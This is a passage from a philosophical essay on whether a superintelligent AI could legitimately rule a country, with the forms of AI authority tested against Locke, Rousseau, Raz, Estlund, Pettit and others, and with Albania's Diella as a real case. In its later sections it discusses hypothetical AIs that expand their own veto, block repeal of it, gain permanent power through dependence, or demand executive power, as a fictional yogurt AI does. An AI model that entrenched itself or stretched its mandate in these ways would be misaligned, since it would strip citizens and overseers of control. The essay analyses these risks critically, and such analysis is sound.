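A machine that is 99 percent accurate overall can still be wrong about many close votes. If 950 of those referendums were lopsided and the machine predicted them all correctly, its ten mistakes were among the 50 close ones, so it got one in five of those wrong. Once voting stops, nobody can find out which predictions are wrong or whether the machine is getting worse.

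But suppose the machine always predicts the vote correctly. On the transcendent reading, the country loses nothing by cancelling the vote, but it gains little except time, because a perfect prediction repeats the voters' errors. The fishing town would still get a 10,000-tonne limit and lose its cod. Someone who holds this reading should want the machine to ignore the predicted vote and impose the right limit.

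On the democratic reading, the people make a law by voting for it, so without a vote there is no law. A bank may be certain that a customer would accept a loan, but she owes it nothing until she accepts. The machine's supporters could reply that this differs from obeying a king, because the people would be bound only by what they would have decided themselves. That answers Rousseau's complaint that a people cannot promise to will whatever another man wills tomorrow. But he defines sovereignty as the exercise of the general will (II.1), and the people are not exercising that will if a machine forecasts their decision and they never make it.

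Without a vote, the country would also have no campaign. To predict a vote in June, the machine has to work out what people would think after arguing about the question all spring. A fisherman who opposes the lower limit in January might have changed his mind in March after hearing a biologist speak. Without the campaign, he never hears the biologist, and he learns that he would have supported a law he still dislikes. The people on the losing side cannot ask for a recount and must trust the machine's prediction that they are a minority.

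Voters who find referendums tedious might still think this exchange fair, but they could get most of the benefit without giving up the vote. In Switzerland, most federal laws take effect without a referendum unless 50,000 citizens ask for one within 100 days. A country could likewise let the machine's predictions take effect unless enough citizens asked for a vote. Rousseau allows silence to count as consent while the people are free to oppose a decision, so he would have much less reason to object to this arrangement.

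### Machines that infer a collective will

Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, recall a 1955 Isaac Asimov story in which a computer called Multivac interviews a single "voter of the year" and then decides who should run the country. They survey the more modest tools that researchers have built. On Polis, people write short statements and vote on one another's, and the software picks out those that appeal to people who otherwise disagree. In generative social choice, a language model writes statements and predicts how each participant would rate them, and the method selects a set that represents every large enough group. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine drafts a joint statement from people's written opinions, predicts how much each person would like it, and repeats the process.

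The early trials were small. The Habermas Machine was tested with groups of about five people, and the generative social choice experiment included 100 people in batches of at most 20. Other researchers have proposed simulating whole citizens' assemblies and using the results to align powerful AI systems with human values.

Revel and Pénigaud suggest a tool they call an AI Reflector. Each person would write an opinion in private, with an AI supplying facts and opposing arguments, and a language model would then summarize where people agree and disagree. They note that this looks like the assembly Rousseau describes in II.3, where each citizen "should think only his own thoughts" and no factions form. But they argue that such tools should inform people and never bind them.

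One of their reasons is that a group may have no single will for a machine to find. In their example, seven voters rank three candidates. Four rank them A, B, C; two rank them B, C, A; and one ranks them C, B, A. If only first choices count, A wins with four votes. If a first choice earns two points and a second choice one, B beats A by nine points to eight. A machine that reported the will of these seven people would have to choose a counting rule, and its choice would decide the winner. A yes-or-no referendum avoids this problem, though somebody still has to choose the question.

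They also argue that citizens can see for themselves that a vote count treats them equally, but cannot see how a language model weighs what they wrote. A model also cannot answer for its decisions as an elected official can, because it will produce a plausible justification for almost anything. These criticisms are fair for the systems they studied, but a superintelligence might do better by explaining how it used each person's opinion and by keeping to the principles it announced.

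Revel and Pénigaud's argument about deference gets stronger as the machine improves. People authorize a ruler on conditions, so somebody has to be able to judge when the ruler has broken those conditions. If everyone believes that the machine's judgment is better than their own, nobody will feel qualified to do this, and the authorization becomes unconditional in practice. Revel and Pénigaud would therefore have the machine in the fishing town publish its estimate and let the meeting set the catch. The town might ignore the estimate and lose its cod, which is a serious drawback of keeping the vote.

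## Whether a ruler far wiser and kinder than its subjects escapes the arguments

A town that votes against good advice may lose its cod, so its people might prefer a ruler that makes no such mistakes and wants nothing for itself. Locke and Rousseau wrote about human rulers, and some of their premises describe human failings. Locke objects that "absolute monarchs are but men" (§13), and so are as partial as anyone else when they judge their own cases. He adds that a man who would have been insolent in the woods of America would probably be no better on a throne (§92). A superintelligence need not be partial or insolent, and if it were also kind, neither remark would be a reason to refuse it.

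But Locke also complains in §13 that subjects must submit to whatever such a ruler does, "whether led by reason, mistake or passion". Since he includes reason, part of his complaint is about having to submit at all, even when the decision is good.

### Creatures of the same species and rank

Locke begins his case against natural rulers in §4 with the premise that creatures "of the same species and rank", born with the same faculties, should be equal, and that none should be subject to another unless God clearly appoints one to rule. This premise does not cover a superintelligence, which is not of our species and does not share our faculties.

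Locke uses the premise of natural equality to show that nobody is born with a right to rule. Without it, he cannot prove that a superior being lacks such a right, but the being must still show that it has one. The only natural source of such a right he mentions in §4 is God's appointment, and no machine can show that God appointed it.

On Locke's account, higher rank alone would not give a superintelligence the right to rule us. In §6 he says that people may not destroy one another as if made for one another's uses, "as the inferior ranks of creatures are for ours". This might suggest that a superintelligence may use us as we use sheep, because we rank below it. But Locke also bases our right to use animals on God's gift of the earth and its beasts to people (§26). And a right based on rank would allow a superintelligence to use us for its own benefit as well as govern us, without obliging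 it to govern for our good.

The subjects would also lose some protection by giving up equality. Locke argues in §6 that no one ought to harm another because people are "all equal and independent". In §5 he quotes the theologian Richard Hooker, who derives the duty to love other people from sharing one nature with them. A being that was not our equal might not owe us this duty, and we would then depend on its kindness without being able to say why it ought to be kind.

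### Whether people are its children

Parents are a better comparison than shepherds, since they rule their children for the children's good and without asking their consent. In *Of Paternal Power*, a chapter of the *Second Treatise*, Locke explains that nobody can be under a law he has no means of knowing. A child cannot yet know the law of reason, so whoever understands for him "must will for him too" (§58). The machine's supporters could argue:

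1. Parents may rule children because children reason so much worse than their parents.
2. Adults reason about government as badly, compared with a superintelligence, as children do compared with adults.
3. So a superintelligence may rule adults as parents rule children.

A superintelligence could well surpass its subjects in understanding as far as parents surpass a child. A six-year-old cannot see why her parents pay into a pension, and a cabinet might be just as unable to see why a superintelligence would move a port. But the analogy with parents misstates Locke, who makes freedom depend on reaching a threshold of understanding. A son becomes free when he can know the law he lives under, which English law presumed at twenty-one, and from then on he is as free as his father, even if his father is much cleverer (§59). Locke also says that "excellency of parts and merit" may place some people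 above the common level, but gives them no jurisdiction over the rest (§54). Adults who can read a statute and keep a contract would still be able to do so after a superintelligence was built, so they would remain free by Locke's test.

The supporters might reply that the machine's laws could be too intricate for any adult to know, which would put everyone below the threshold again. On Locke's premises, the laws would be at fault, because a law does not bind people who cannot know it (§57). The machine would have to write laws that people could follow.

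Parental power is also temporary. Locke compares it to swaddling clothes, which age and reason loosen until they drop off (§55). A machine that modeled itself on good parents would teach its subjects to govern themselves and then step down. Its supporters could answer that its subjects will never catch up with it, and so resemble the people in §60, whose disabilities keep them from ever understanding the law and who remain under the care of others for life. But §60 covers only people who lack the ordinary degree of human reason, and a whole population cannot fall short of what is ordinary.

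Another of Locke's examples, an absolute monarch who inherits the throne as a newborn (§61), helps the supporters more. His mother, nurse and tutors would govern him, yet he would still be king. A people might likewise remain sovereign while the machine acted as its regent. But a regent steps down when the king grows up, and Locke says this early government only prepares the child to rule "better and sooner".

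The comparison with children also undermines the referendum. Children cannot validly appoint their own guardian, so if adults are too childlike to govern themselves, their vote to appoint the machine is also invalid. The supporters therefore cannot claim both that the machine rules by consent and that it rules as a parent.

### God-like princes

Locke knew that peoples had trusted good rulers with almost unlimited power, and he did not think them foolish. Early peoples deferred to one "good and excellent Man" as to "a kind of Natural Authority" (§94). In later kingdoms this trust took the form of prerogative, the executive's power to act for the public good without legal authorization and sometimes against the law. A king may, for example, pull down an innocent man's house to stop a fire from spreading (§159). Locke says a good prince "cannot have too much prerogative" (§164). The English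 let their wisest kings enlarge it because they saw that these kings acted for the public good (§165).

In §166 Locke says that "god-like princes" had "some title to arbitrary power", by the argument that absolute monarchy is the best government because God rules the universe that way. Supporters of rule by a superintelligence could quote this, but Locke is probably being ironic, since he attacks absolute monarchy throughout the book. He ends the paragraph by defining prerogative as "nothing but the power of doing public good without a rule", and says that nobody in a society can have a right to harm the people. So a god-like prince has wide discretion to do good, but not arbitrary power as Locke usually means it.

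Locke also repeats an old saying that the reigns of good kings have been the most dangerous to their people's liberties. A worse successor claims the good king's freedom of action as a right of the crown and uses it to do harm. The people then recover their rights only after a struggle, and sometimes after public disorder.

Locke's concern about successors would probably apply even to a superintelligence that was never replaced, because its engineers would update it or it would rewrite itself. After fifty years it might have little in common with the system the voters approved except its name. Each new version would in effect be a successor, and would inherit the same unlimited discretion. Also, if one country prospered under a machine that broke the law for everybody's good, another country's government could cite that precedent to justify rule by a worse machine.

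If a machine could prove that its aims would survive every revision, that would remove the first danger but not the second. Even then, Locke's account of the good kings would not support a permanent grant of power, because their subjects accepted what the kings did after seeing the results and never promised to accept whatever the kings did next.

### Rousseau's shepherd

Rousseau calls the family the first model of political societies, but says that states differ from it because a father loves his children, while a ruler has only the pleasure of commanding (I.2). This difference might disappear if engineers built a superintelligence that cared about people and took no pleasure in commanding them. But Rousseau also says that children owe their father no obedience once they can look after themselves, and that the family then stays together only by choice, so a father's love gives him no right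 to rule his grown children.

In the same chapter Rousseau makes fun of an argument that the philosopher Philo attributed to the emperor Caligula. Caligula reasoned that shepherds are superior in nature to their flocks, so rulers, the shepherds of men, are superior in nature to their peoples. He concluded that either kings were gods or men were beasts. The argument is absurd coming from Caligula, who was a man, but a superintelligence could seriously claim such superiority. That claim still would not show that anyone had a duty to obey, since sheep do no wrong by escaping, even if their shepherd is entitled to pen them.

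Rousseau also answers Aristotle, who said that some people are born for slavery. He agrees that people born in slavery are fit for it, but says that Aristotle "took the effect for the cause". Slaves lose even the desire to escape, and love their condition as the companions of Ulysses loved being animals. After three generations under a superintelligence, people might be unable to govern themselves, and a visitor might conclude that they needed it to rule them. Rousseau would say that its rule had caused their inability, which therefore could not justify having put them under it.

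### The despot who could be God

Five years after *The Social Contract*, Rousseau wrote that he would like the despot to be a god. The Marquis de Mirabeau had sent him a book defending "legal despotism", in which an absolute monarch governs by natural laws that are supposed to be evident to everyone. Rousseau's reply of 26 July 1767, *Lettre a Monsieur le Marquis de Mirabeau*, made two main objections. First, governing depends on combinations and exceptions that the public can never see clearly. Second, even rulers who know their true interests follow their passions, like a spendthrift who knows he is ruining himself and keeps spending. He told Mirabeau that the system would suit the people of Utopia but was worthless for the children of Adam.

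Neither objection clearly applies to a superintelligence. It could keep track of far more combinations and exceptions than any minister, and it is not human.

Rousseau then says that the great problem in politics is to find a form of government that puts the law above man, and compares it to squaring the circle. He admits he thinks the problem has no solution, and in that case he would go to the other extreme and set up the most arbitrary despotism possible. He writes, "Je voudrois que le Despote pût être Dieu" ("I wish the despot could be God"). He sees nothing bearable between the strictest democracy and the most perfect Hobbesian system. But then he thinks of Caligula, Nero and Tiberius, and says he rolls on the ground and groans at being a man. He adds a second problem, to find a way of choosing each new despot that would keep out men like Nero, and calls this a mad idea.

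The machine's supporters can fairly claim that a benevolent superintelligence with no successor would solve the second problem, and that it would come closer than any king to the despot Rousseau wished for. His letter to Mirabeau shows that much of his hostility to despots came from what human despots were like. But in the letter he is choosing the least bad government after giving up hope of a good one, and he doesn't say that anyone would have a duty to obey a divine despot. In *The Social Contract*, even a lawgiver of superior intelligence needs the people's vote to make laws. The letter is also a weak basis for revising his theory, because in it he pleads illness and begs Mirabeau to send him no more books.

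### Acting better on one's own reasons

The best-known modern argument for obeying the wiser comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who asked what could justify subjecting one's will to someone else's. He called his answer the service conception of authority, and he modified and defended it in *The Problem of Authority* (Raz 2006). In his view, an authority is legitimate over a person if she would act better on the reasons that already apply to her by following its directives than by following her own judgment, and if acting well on the matter is more important than deciding for herself.

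A dairy farmer, for instance, has good reason to avoid making her customers ill. If a food agency's rules keep her milk safer than her own judgment would, the agency has authority over how she treats the milk, but not over whom she marries. Even if it could predict a happier match, she should make that choice herself.

A superintelligence would meet the first condition on most subjects, so the dispute would be about the second. Rousseau would say that people must make their own laws, just as they must choose for themselves whom to marry, because citizens stay free only if they make the laws they obey. Locke lets a people hand lawmaking to a king, so he could treat much of it more like food safety, which people can leave to experts.

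Even if lawmaking met both conditions, Raz's conception would not support permanent rule. The machine's authority would end on any subject where it stopped improving on people's own judgment, regardless of the constitution. The referendum would also matter much less than its supporters think, because by these two conditions a machine that qualified would have authority before anyone voted, and a vote could not make up for failing them.

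### Being right and being boss

Estlund (2007), in *Democratic Authority*, accepts that some people know better than others what the state should do, but denies that this entitles them to rule. He calls inferring authority from expertise the "expert/boss fallacy", and asks the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor knows more than her patient, but her right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent.

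Most people have never consented to their government, so Estlund looks for a justification of authority that every qualified point of view could accept. He doesn't count the views of the crazy or the vicious as qualified, but he does count many that are simply wrong. On this view, even if the pope had direct access to God's will, that would not entitle the state to coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine.

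Reasonable people can always doubt a human expert, but they might find it harder to doubt a superintelligence that had cured cancer and forecast harvests correctly for thirty years. That record would be little evidence of good judgment on questions of value, however. A Catholic and an atheist might both trust the machine on vaccines but refuse to take its word on whether scientists may experiment on embryos. So Estlund's objection is strong for laws that settle questions of value and much weaker for laws that settle technical questions.

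The economist Bryan Caplan thought Estlund was too hard on human experts as well. In an online debate, he pointed out that a majority bosses people just as much as a panel of economists with the power of review. Estlund agreed in Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006), but added that some bosses can give a good answer to his question. Caplan replied, in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006), that "because I know best" is a better answer than "because there are more of us". He also suspected that Estlund's appeal to what people can generally accept was close to a circular defence of democracy.

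Caplan's reply works against anyone who thinks that numbers alone confer authority, but Estlund doesn't hold that view. He points out that tossing a coin would be as fair as voting, yet nobody would accept it as a way to make laws. He compares democracy to a jury trial, whose verdict binds people even when it is wrong, partly because trials tend to get it right. For him, democracy need only be the most accurate procedure acceptable to all qualified points of view, so a machine's greater accuracy would not by itself justify replacing democracy.

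The example of the doctor could help the machine's supporters, because citizens who voted for the machine have consented, as a patient does, though those who voted against it have not. Estlund raises the possibility that some conditions void a refusal, just as a threat voids consent. The supporters might then say that nobody may refuse a ruler who would prevent a famine. But citizens could take the machine's advice on preventing the famine without accepting it as their ruler.

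### A kind master

The philosopher Philip Pettit would object to a superintelligent ruler even if it were always kind. In *Domination and Subordination* (2026), he explains that for the Romans, a free person could make a standard range of choices under the law's protection, whatever anyone else wished. A slave had no such freedom, "no matter how much latitude their master chose to give them". Pettit counts Rousseau among the later thinkers who took up this idea, which fits Rousseau's remark about liberty in the *Letters Written from the Mountain*.

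A kind master gives his slave a better life, but can change his mind at any time. Under the original referendum, a woman might choose her own work, friends and religion for sixty years, but only because the machine kept allowing it. Pettit would call her unfree throughout, even if she never noticed.

Pettit is replying to the philosopher Niko Kolodny, who in 2023 challenged the use of this ideal to decide what the state should do. Kolodny thinks that many complaints about power really come from an aversion to ranking below other people. If so, citizens all equally subject to a machine might have less to complain about than a king's subjects, as long as no company or official controlled it. But someone could dislike ranking below a machine just as much, and Rousseau's objection to obeying another's will does not depend on rank.

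### Whether rulers and ruled must be of similar intelligence

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of government assume rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. Citizens must be able to follow the reasons for a law and contest decisions they think arbitrary. On Rost's reading, even Raz requires that citizens can judge an authority's record.

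Rost tests this assumption on a much milder arrangement than permanent rule, in which a superintelligence has authority over a few listed matters, human institutions can suspend or dissolve its role, and its authority needs regular renewal. Rost also assumes it is at least trying to do its job. The arrangement still fails four of six tests for structural reasons. Better institutions might fix two of the failures, the tendency of the superintelligence's powers to grow and the danger of depending on a single system. Fixing the other two, legitimacy and domination, would need new political theory.

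On legitimacy, Rost distinguishes reasoning that people cannot see from reasoning they could not follow even if they saw all of it. Engineers may solve the first problem, but not the second. On domination, Rost argues that a formal power to overrule the machine is not enough if people cannot use it in practice.

The usual checks on officials might also fail together if nobody can judge a superintelligence's work. Even when a central bank explains itself badly, legislators can see whether it has met its inflation target, question its governor and appoint someone else. Each of these checks requires overseers who can judge the bank's work. A superintelligence's powers could meanwhile grow lawfully, as legislatures saw how well it handled one subject and voted to give it another.

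Rost may exaggerate how often people would be unable to understand the machine's reasons. A mathematician may need years to find a proof that colleagues can check in an afternoon. Similarly, a superintelligence might discover a good law by methods nobody could follow, then defend it with evidence anyone could examine. This would work for a catch limit, which the fishing town could test over a few seasons, but less well for a pension scheme that voters had to accept or reject fifty years before they knew the results.

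Rost also considers the objection that a superintelligence was bound to fail tests drawn from democratic theory. Rost replies that existing institutions get mixed results on the same tests, so the tests do not fail everything. But those institutions all have human members, so their results do not show that the tests are fair to a ruler of another kind. Rost says a superintelligence might fare better under a different theory, if that theory could base legitimacy on something other than reasons that citizens understand.

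Rost says that theorists have assumed comparable intelligence without stating it. Locke came close to stating it in 1689, when he based natural equality on "the use of the same faculties" (§4). His account of resistance also depends on something like it, because the people must be able to recognize when a ruler has betrayed them. Rousseau fits Rost's account less well, because he required the people's vote even though he admitted that they would not understand the lawgiver's reasons.

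## The five forms of authorization tested against both arguments

Rost's test case, in which a superintelligence has authority over a few listed matters for a renewable period, combines two of the five forms of authorization. Locke and Rousseau would each accept some of the five and reject others, so each form needs its own verdict. In the table, a "valid" grant, even a foolish one, gives the AI a right to act and citizens a duty to accept what it does. The verdicts assume a free and informed vote, and "disputed" marks those that depend on a contested reading.

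| Form | Locke, if parliament grants it | Locke, if the people grant it | Rousseau | Deciding premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Valid | Valid | Valid | Whoever votes on a draft makes the law |
| Administration | Valid; disputed if the laws are vague | Valid | Valid | Applying a law is not making one |
| Lawmaking for a fixed term | Void; disputed if parliament can cancel the AI's laws | Valid | Void; disputed | Locke: a parliament may not make legislators. Rousseau: nobody can will for a people |
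| Veto, repealable at any time | Valid | Valid | Valid | Those who gave the power can take it back |
| Veto, locked for ten years | Void | Valid | Void | Locke: as for a fixed term. Rousseau: a people cannot make a law it cannot break |
| Veto, never repealable | Void | Valid until the AI betrays its trust | Void | Locke: a perpetual trust binds. Rousseau: sovereignty has no separable parts |
| The same veto, with the AI interpreting its own list | Void | Void | Void | Locke: nobody can grant arbitrary power |
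| Permanent rule | Void | Void; disputed if the AI must keep to published laws | Void | Locke: nobody can grant arbitrary power. Rousseau: nothing can stand above the sovereign |

### Drafting

A law drafted by an AI binds nobody until a parliament or the people vote for it. Parliaments already leave drafting to lawyers, and Locke's rule against transferring the lawmaking power would not stop a parliament from using a superintelligence instead. Rousseau's lawgiver also drafts laws that only a free vote of the people can make binding.

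The vote protects people less if only the AI may propose laws. Suppose voters adopt its plan to close small rural schools and regret it six years later. If the AI never drafts a repeal, they can't vote on one, so the AI can keep the law in force even though it has no right to make laws. A parliament that gave the AI this monopoly would also give away part of the power the people had entrusted to it, because parliament could no longer pass any law the AI declined to draft. Locke would presumably call that void. Rousseau's position is less clear, since on Putterman's reading he lets only the government propose laws. But his fixed assemblies would at least let voters replace the AI with a drafter willing to propose the repeal.

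### Administration, and Albania's AI "minister"

Locke expects a legislature to leave the execution of its laws to others, but he says in §153 that it keeps the power "to resume it out of those hands" when it finds cause, and to punish bad administration. A parliament may therefore let an AI pay pensions, as long as it can switch the AI off. Rousseau reaches the same conclusion from his premise that a people can transmit its power but not its will, and he lets the people dismiss an official without giving a reason. The conclusion becomes disputed when a statute is vague and the AI fills in the rest, because Wurman would then say the AI is making the law.

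The best-known real case is Diella, a chatbot on the Albanian government's website. In September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that it would join his cabinet and oversee public procurement. Tirana Times (2025) reported his promise that it would be immune to bribes, intimidation and favouritism. Diella received much less legal authority than its title suggests. According to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025), the decree approving the cabinet did not list Diella among the ministers and made Rama responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister". Albania's constitution requires every minister to be a natural person. A month after the announcement, an IT specialist told DW that Diella was "just a chatbot", and DW found no evidence that it decided anything.

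The opposition leader, Sali Berisha, asked "Who will control Diella?" and promised to take the matter to the Constitutional Court, Channels TV reported. Under the decree, Rama controls Diella. Startmag's *Why Diella, the virtual minister of Albania created with AI, ended up in the dock* reports that Berisha's Democratic Party brought a case, arguing that an algorithm in the cabinet undermines the constitution's rules on the structure of government and the separation of powers. The judges were due to take it up on 2 June 2026. Rama has not dropped the project, and on 25 September he told the United Nations General Assembly that Albania had created Diella to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable, according to *Rama* (2026) in the Kosovo newspaper Zëri.

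Locke and Rousseau would have few objections to Diella's present role, since it makes no laws and neither says that an official must be human. The Albanian lawyer Sokol Hazizaj told DW that a minister is accountable to citizens and that no algorithm can be. Locke's §153 supports part of this. A parliament can remove an algorithm from a job but can hardly punish it, so a person has to answer for what it does, and the decree names one.

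Rama's promise of incorruptible tenders also depends on the people who build the system. ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reports that a year after the appointment, the agency that developed Diella was under investigation for allegedly rigging tenders. Startmag, citing the Austrian newspaper *Der Standard*, adds that Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors ordered house arrest for the agency's director and deputy director. The allegations concern officials, not anything Diella did, but they matter for Rousseau's argument from partiality because an AI's builders may have friends to enrich even if the AI has none.

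Chung and Schiff (2025), in *AI and the Social Contract*, judge the AI systems that governments already use by the theories of Hobbes, Locke, Rousseau, Rawls and Nozick, and conclude that current practice falls short of all five. Locke lets a government infer consent from someone staying and using its services, but this assumes that the person could leave. Chung and Schiff point out that people who cannot file taxes or claim welfare without an automated system cannot realistically opt out. They draw on Locke to argue that officials must be able to reverse an AI's decisions where rights are at stake, and on Rousseau to argue that citizens should help write the rules, for example in citizens' assemblies and design workshops.

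Their use of Locke fits §153 well. They go further than Rousseau in expecting citizens to design the administration, which he left to officials. But they also ask for less than he did, because he wanted the whole people to vote on the law that the officials apply, and a workshop of forty citizens is no substitute for that vote.

### Lawmaking for a fixed term

Suppose parliament gives an AI the power to make any law for five years. If parliament can cancel the grant by an ordinary vote, the grant is valid on Mortenson and Bagley's reading of Locke and void on Wurman's. If parliament cannot cancel it until the five years end, the grant is void on both readings.

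However, the people may make the same grant. Locke says in §132 that a majority may place lawmaking in other hands for a limited time and then reassign it. The AI would have to govern by published laws, and the people would have to keep the means of removing it when its term ended.

Rousseau would reject authorizing the AI to rule for a fixed term, whether five years or five days. He holds that a will is either one's own or someone else's, and even his dictator, who may suspend every law to save the state, cannot make laws. On Tuck's reading, though, the AI could make ordinary laws as the people's agent while the people voted on fundamental ones. Rousseau might also accept the AI's unchallenged laws as the people's own if citizens could force a vote on any of them, as the Swiss can, but the AI would then be doing something closer to drafting laws than making them.

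Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, sets a standard that falls between Locke's and Rousseau's. Lazar argues that even a competent ruler who uses power wisely and follows fair procedures has no right to rule unless the people have authorized that rule and can withdraw their authorization. Such authorization leaves the people collectively self-determining because it puts the ruler under their effective control.

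They must also be able to tell whether the ruler is acting within it. In Lazar's example, a town lets a computer pick 100 litter constables at random, in secret, and keeps no record. When a constable orders someone to pick up a crisp packet, nobody can check that he holds the office, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give him any authority.

By this standard, an AI could make laws for five years if voters could end its term and a reasonably competent citizen could verify that it was keeping to its mandate. Rousseau would also require the people to ratify each law. Locke is less demanding, at least in §243, where a people that has granted power permanently cannot take it back from a ruler that has kept its trust.

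### A veto over engineered pathogens

Suppose a country bans the release of engineered pathogens and lets a superintelligence block any law that would permit it, but not pass laws or give orders. Voters have a good reason to want this, since one release could kill millions and a frightened parliament could quickly legalize it. But they could come to regret it, because a later government might want to release an engineered virus that spread immunity to a plague, much as Australia released a virus in 1950 to kill the rabbits that were stripping its farmland.

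Rousseau and Locke differ on whether a veto counts as lawmaking. Rousseau separates the two, since his tribunate may block laws but not make them. Locke says in §151 that an executive has a share in the legislative if every law requires its consent. On Locke's account, a parliament that creates an independent veto is appointing part of a new legislature, which only the people may do.

If voters can abolish the veto at any time, both philosophers can accept it. A majority that wants a release has to vote twice, once to abolish the veto and once to permit the release, with some time to think in between. Locke could also accept a veto created by parliament, provided an ordinary vote could end it, because parliament would have decided the policy itself and given nothing away permanently. The grant needs to say that the AI may not block the veto's repeal. Otherwise, since a law that abolishes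 the veto is arguably a law that permits a release, the AI could block that law and make the veto permanent.

Locke and Rousseau disagree once voters have to wait ten years before they can repeal the veto. Locke would treat the grant as a limited power for a limited time if the people made it, but he would call it void if parliament made it, because it would put one kind of law beyond the next parliament's reach. Rousseau would call it void even if every citizen voted for it. He says in I.7 that a people cannot impose on itself a law it cannot break, and the people could not break this one for ten years. But he did let Poland require the same solemnity to repeal a law as to pass it, so he might accept a ten-year wait if the veto had also taken ten years to adopt.

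Suppose a plague arrives in the fourth year and the voters approve a virus that would stop it, but the AI vetoes the law. For Rousseau, the AI has no authority to do so, and the people's vote stands. Locke would ask whether the AI was betraying its trust. The people gave it the veto to protect their lives, and under §149 the purpose of a trust limits the power given under it. Vetoing the law out of honest doubt about the virus would not be a betrayal, but letting people die to follow the exact wording of the grant probably would be.

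Making the veto permanent changes little for Locke. The legislature he imagines in §213 includes a hereditary prince whose agreement every law needs, so a veto with no end date was part of a constitution he regarded as lawful. The AI's veto would not be arbitrary power if the list was short and the courts decided what it covered. The people would keep control of the army, taxes and every other subject of legislation. They could recover the veto if the AI betrayed them, but they could not abolish it just because they had changed their minds.

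Rousseau says that the sovereign cannot alienate even a part of itself (I.7), and that sovereignty cannot be divided because "will either is, or is not, general" (II.2). His verdict is therefore clear, but his arguments are weaker here than against a master. A people that had lost the right to legalize pathogens would still meet, tax itself and make its other laws, so the claim that it had dissolved seems far-fetched. Its members would also still be moral agents. His remaining argument is that somebody would stand above the sovereign on this one subject. Rousseau's defender could add that if a people may grant one permanent veto, it may grant twenty, and there is no obvious number at which it stops being sovereign.

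Supporters of a permanent veto could also draw on Lazar's view that a good enough purpose can sometimes justify power that people would otherwise have grounds to reject. Preventing a pandemic is surely such a purpose. But Lazar adds that this justification fails if a less objectionable method would achieve a comparable result, and that the objection leaves a moral residue even when the purpose outweighs it. A veto that voters could repeal in two referendums a year apart would stop nearly every hasty release, so supporters of a permanent one would have to show that voters would still be too dangerous to trust after thinking about it for a year.

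The last variation lets the AI decide what its own list covers. The AI blocks a law on beer brewed with modified yeast, because modified microbes can mutate. It then blocks the budget of a hospital laboratory that stores samples, and an election law that would help a party opposed to the veto. It might sincerely think each step necessary, but with nobody to correct it, the list no longer limits it. The German court feared this when it refused to let the European Union determine the extent of its own powers. If the people cannot repeal the veto either, Locke's verdict changes, because the AI then holds power without settled limits or a judge to appeal to, and nobody can grant such power.

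An AI that interprets its own list does much less harm if the people can still repeal the veto, since voters can answer a silly ruling about beer by abolishing it. Otherwise an independent court has to interpret the list, and the AI has to obey the court's rulings. A clever lawyer might persuade the judges that a dangerous virus was a vaccine, and a people that wants a limited veto has to accept some risk of this kind.

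### Permanent rule

A parliament that permanently transfers all its power to an AI breaks Locke's rule in §141, however well the AI governs. A people that does so by referendum tries to grant arbitrary power, which none of its members has. Readers who reject Locke's theology still have to explain how the majority acquired the right to subject children and those who voted no to that power.

Locke's verdict is disputable only under the milder terms, which require the AI to follow published laws and obey independent courts. On Layman's reading, even that grant of power is void if nothing could stop the AI from breaking those laws.

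No reading of Rousseau helps the machine's supporters here. His argument from partiality might fail against a perfectly impartial machine, but his claims that a people cannot have a superior and that nobody can promise unlimited obedience would still apply.

### How a fixed term becomes permanent

A country can end up under permanent AI rule without ever voting for it. Suppose voters let an AI make the laws for five years and then renew its term four times. Before the first renewal, the old ministries could have taken over again within weeks. By the fourth, the people who knew how to write a pension law have retired, and the laws fill 30,000 pages. Nobody is sure which clause keeps the hospitals solvent. Under the constitution, the AI's power still lapses unless the people renew it, but refusing to renew it would now throw the country into chaos.

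Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes one way this could happen. People who compete with AI may put less effort into learning skills, which would leave the next generation with fewer skilled people to learn from. Carvalho also retells a television story about a superintelligent yogurt that gives the American government a plan to clear the national debt. As the yogurt expected, the government departs from the plan and the economy collapses. The yogurt then demands supreme executive power in return for a rescue.

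Carvalho worries mainly about the people who will own AI, and treats the worst outcomes as unlikely. But people could become as dependent on an honest machine as they do on the scheming yogurt in the story, because a machine that did its job well would give them just as little reason to keep practising self-government.

In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar (2024) argues that an AI which learns for itself and acts beyond the effective control of the people who deployed it may hold power in its own right, and so be more than their tool. A fixed-term lawmaker would hold power in this way once voters depended on it too much to let its term lapse, whatever end date the constitution set. Chung and Schiff's complaint about individuals would then apply to the whole country, which would have no real way out.

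For Locke, the first grant could be valid and the fourth renewal void, even if their wording were identical. A people may lend out its lawmaking but not give up the means of its own preservation, and by the fourth renewal it would be doing both. Rousseau would reject even the first grant, and would add that a vote cast in fear of the alternative is only acclamation. Randolph's time limit has the same weakness, since it helps only if someone can take over when it expires.

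A constitution could make the end of a term less frightening by keeping the AI's laws in force afterward. Otherwise, a vote against renewal would repeal most of the statute book at once. France's provisional government kept many Vichy rules in 1944 for much the same reason.

Rousseau's plan for the tribunate suggests a stronger safeguard. He wanted the law to suspend the tribunes for set periods. The law could likewise suspend the AI for six months in every five years, while parliament made the laws. A serious objection is that the country would be worse governed during those months, and some people might die if the AI's laws had been saving lives. But if the country could not manage for six months without the AI, it would learn this while the AI was still willing to return on the old terms.

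In the constitution it published for its AI model Claude in 2026, Anthropic says it expects to let AIs do more on their own as trust in them grows. It regards giving them irrevocable forms of high-stakes power as a substantially further step that calls for extreme caution, and wants to avoid it for now wherever possible. It also warns that people might take this step by accident, as the country with the 30,000-page statute book did. Anthropic's reasons are prudential, so they would weaken as the evidence about AI improved, but Rousseau's would not. He would treat a good record as a reason to keep the AI in office for another term, and would still insist that the people be free to dismiss it.
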